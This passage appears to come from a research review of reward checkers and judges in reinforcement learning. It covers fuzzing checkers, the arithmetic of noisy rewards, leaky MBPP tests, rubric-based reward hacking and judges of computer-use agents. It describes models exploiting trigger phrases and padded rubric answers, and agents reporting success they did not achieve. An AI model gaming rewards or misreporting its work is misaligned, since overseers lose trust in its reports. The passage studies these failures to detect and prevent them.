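The spread between checkers also depends on the test set. Xin scored each checker only on formats it was designed to handle, so the four weren't tested on quite the same inputs. When she left out 2,000 artificial answers, the range narrowed to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers changed places. Real models won't produce all these formats equally often, so the percentages aren't error rates for real use, but the tests do identify specific faults that a developer can fix.

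### Fuzzing a checker before training

Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of deliberately odd inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed three small checkers that had realistic bugs planted in them. For example, one accepted a response if the first number in it was right, even if the final answer was different. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong tool commands (structured instructions that an agent sends to other software) and 56% of wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of these, though Ray had designed the faults and the fixes together.

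Ray added the fixes one at a time, so the results show which matter most. The faulty checker accepted 437 of 500 wrong tool commands. Requiring the right tool name reduced this to 374, and also checking the values in the command reduced it to 187. After three further checks on the command's format were added, the checker accepted none.

Stricter checking can leave more answers unread. On 100 mathematical test cases, Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 wrong ones, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76 of the 100 cases, compared with Math-Verify's 90. A third tool, which checks commands, accepted none of 80 bad commands, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

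Faults like these are easy to find by trial and error. In 94 of 100 mathematical trials, a search program given only the rewards needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the checker accepted. In a simple simulation of training, another program kept the responses that scored well and varied them. Its average reward reached 0.97, although only about 15% of its responses were correct.

### How random errors affect training

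In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each question, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The learning signal is each attempt's distance from that average.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of how checkers' errors affect this process. They start with errors that depend only on whether an attempt is right. Let A be the false acceptance rate and R the false rejection rate. A right attempt earns 1 − R on average, and a wrong one earns A. The gap between them is

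(1 − R) − A = 1 − A − R

With a perfect checker the gap would be 1. If a share s of the attempts is right, the average reward is s(1 − R) + (1 − s)A. Subtracting this average gives

signal for a right attempt = (1 − s) × (1 − A − R)

signal for a wrong attempt = −s × (1 − A − R)

Random errors therefore multiply both signals by the same factor. The next table shows the effect when a quarter of the attempts are right, with A = 0.2 and R = 0.1.

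| | Perfect checker | Checker with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, right attempt | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average reward, wrong attempt | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average reward, all attempts | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Signal for a right attempt | +0.75 | +0.525 |
| Signal for a wrong attempt | −0.25 | −0.175 |

Both signals shrink to 70% but keep their direction, so the model should still learn, but more slowly. Fiedler used the same factor to measure how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. For the two FACTS Grounding judges, it would be about 0.36. At 0 the model learns nothing useful, and below 0 training favours wrong answers. Some training methods also divide the signal by the spread of rewards in the group, which rescales it again.

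Experiments roughly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi cite one that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, for which the formula gives a factor of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Why systematic errors do more harm

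The formula assumes that no kind of wrong answer is more likely to pass than another. Suppose a checker accepts every response that consists of a certain empty phrase, and the model writes this phrase once in a thousand attempts. The measured false acceptance rate is then about 0.1%, and the formula predicts almost no harm. But the phrase earns a reward of 1 every time, while genuine attempts at hard questions may earn 0.25 on average. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, which raises the false acceptance rate even though the checker hasn't changed.

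Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any wrong answer that contained a particular trigger word. A model trained with this checker got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. In the collapsed training run that alerted Zhao and colleagues, 94% of the model's outputs were eventually just the same empty opening.

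Strengthening the judge helps, but the benefit may not last. In another experiment in the review, training the judge further on known triggers prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A fresh search then found new triggers that the strengthened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies tested defences against such triggers during training, each on one task or a few models. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

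### Training on a leaky test suite

A checker's systematic error does less damage if the model can't turn it into a general trick. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with a checker people use, the MBPP suite of short Python tasks. It has only about three tests per task, so certain wrong programs always pass.

Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing a much larger set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

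Of the attempts rewarded under the original tests, 8.8% were false acceptances, which failed the larger test set. Zhang audited all 2,821 false acceptances and verified 47.6% as wrong code, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Verified wrong code therefore made up about 4% of all rewarded attempts. The 47.6% comes from an exploratory analysis, and earlier versions of the audit rules produced estimates of 69% and then 60%. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

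Zhang found no sign that the model learned to exploit the leak. False acceptances were about as common in the first training steps as later. For most of the recurring faults Zhang examined, the untrained models' accepted programs produced the same wrong outputs at least as often. For the most common fault, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single program that passed the tests. The leaky tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making.

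Training on the leaky tests did little harm. The model trained on them earned 8.4 points more reward during training but scored only 0.2 points lower than the other model on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. When a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. A mistake that passes on one task also probably won't help on another, unlike an empty phrase that fools the checker on any task.

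Runs twice as long with the other two models also showed no rise in false acceptances, but for one of those models the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model or longer tasks could give a different result.

Before training, Zhang also predicted which tasks would produce false acceptances. He sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts closely matched the pattern during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). About half of the false acceptances came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so a developer could remove many false acceptances by repairing a few test suites.

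### Reward hacking with rubrics

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer to test, so developers use rubrics, which split a good answer into separate criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one, in separate runs. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted a judgment as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

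| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise under the weak judge may be because the model ran out of genuine improvements, so more of the new credits would be the judge's mistakes. But the model's answers also seem to have got worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

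The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In about 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. If a criterion requires both the lighthouse's closing date and the reason it closed, the judge might accept the date alone. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

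A stronger judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi found that even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, while the same kind of judge without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded including particular content, so the model could score higher by adding more.

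*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term. To detect it, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly grades the same answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. If the training judge scores every answer two points too high, the gap between the two judges' scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to produce what the training judge overrates.

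This check requires a second judge, which can be expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the model being trained. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the three strong judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until about the end, so it didn't show when to stop.

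Other remedies change the rubric. Rubric Dropout removes a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. Either could be combined with a stronger judge.

### When the agent reports its own success

A confident tone matters most when a judge can't easily see what happened. Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing, and judge models read a record of each run to decide whether the agent completed its task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 such runs that people had labelled. The judges accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Two thirds of their errors were acceptances of an unfinished task.

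In one run, the agent reported success even though the command the task required never appears in the record. Sun and colleagues found that the judges rely heavily on agents' own accounts. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5% to 7%. Removing the thoughts alone changed 11.6%, so a good part of the effect came from removing the list of actions.

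Long runs are harder to judge. On OSWorld, a separate benchmark, the false acceptance rate of eight judges rose from 20% to 37% for runs longer than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the judges see only the last five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete. That is probably only part of the reason, since showing judges up to 16 screenshots didn't improve their accuracy on the main set. Also, OSWorld's labels come from automatic checks that are sometimes wrong.

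Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to be less lenient. They trained it on about 97,000 examples on which several strong judges had agreed, then ran a short round of reinforcement learning that focused on failed runs the model had wrongly accepted. The table compares the resulting model, OS-Shepherd-9B, with the original and three others. The hard set consists mostly of runs on which the human annotators had disagreed.

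| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted, hard set | Successful runs rejected, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 4% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 23% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 1% | 86% | 2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

The training removed most of the leniency on the full set and about half of it on the hard set, but the new judge rejects many more successful runs. That is probably a good trade for training an agent, because a false acceptance rewards the agent for claiming success it didn't achieve. All these runs were finished before the judges saw them, so the figures don't show how accurately OS-Shepherd would judge an agent that was learning from its verdicts.
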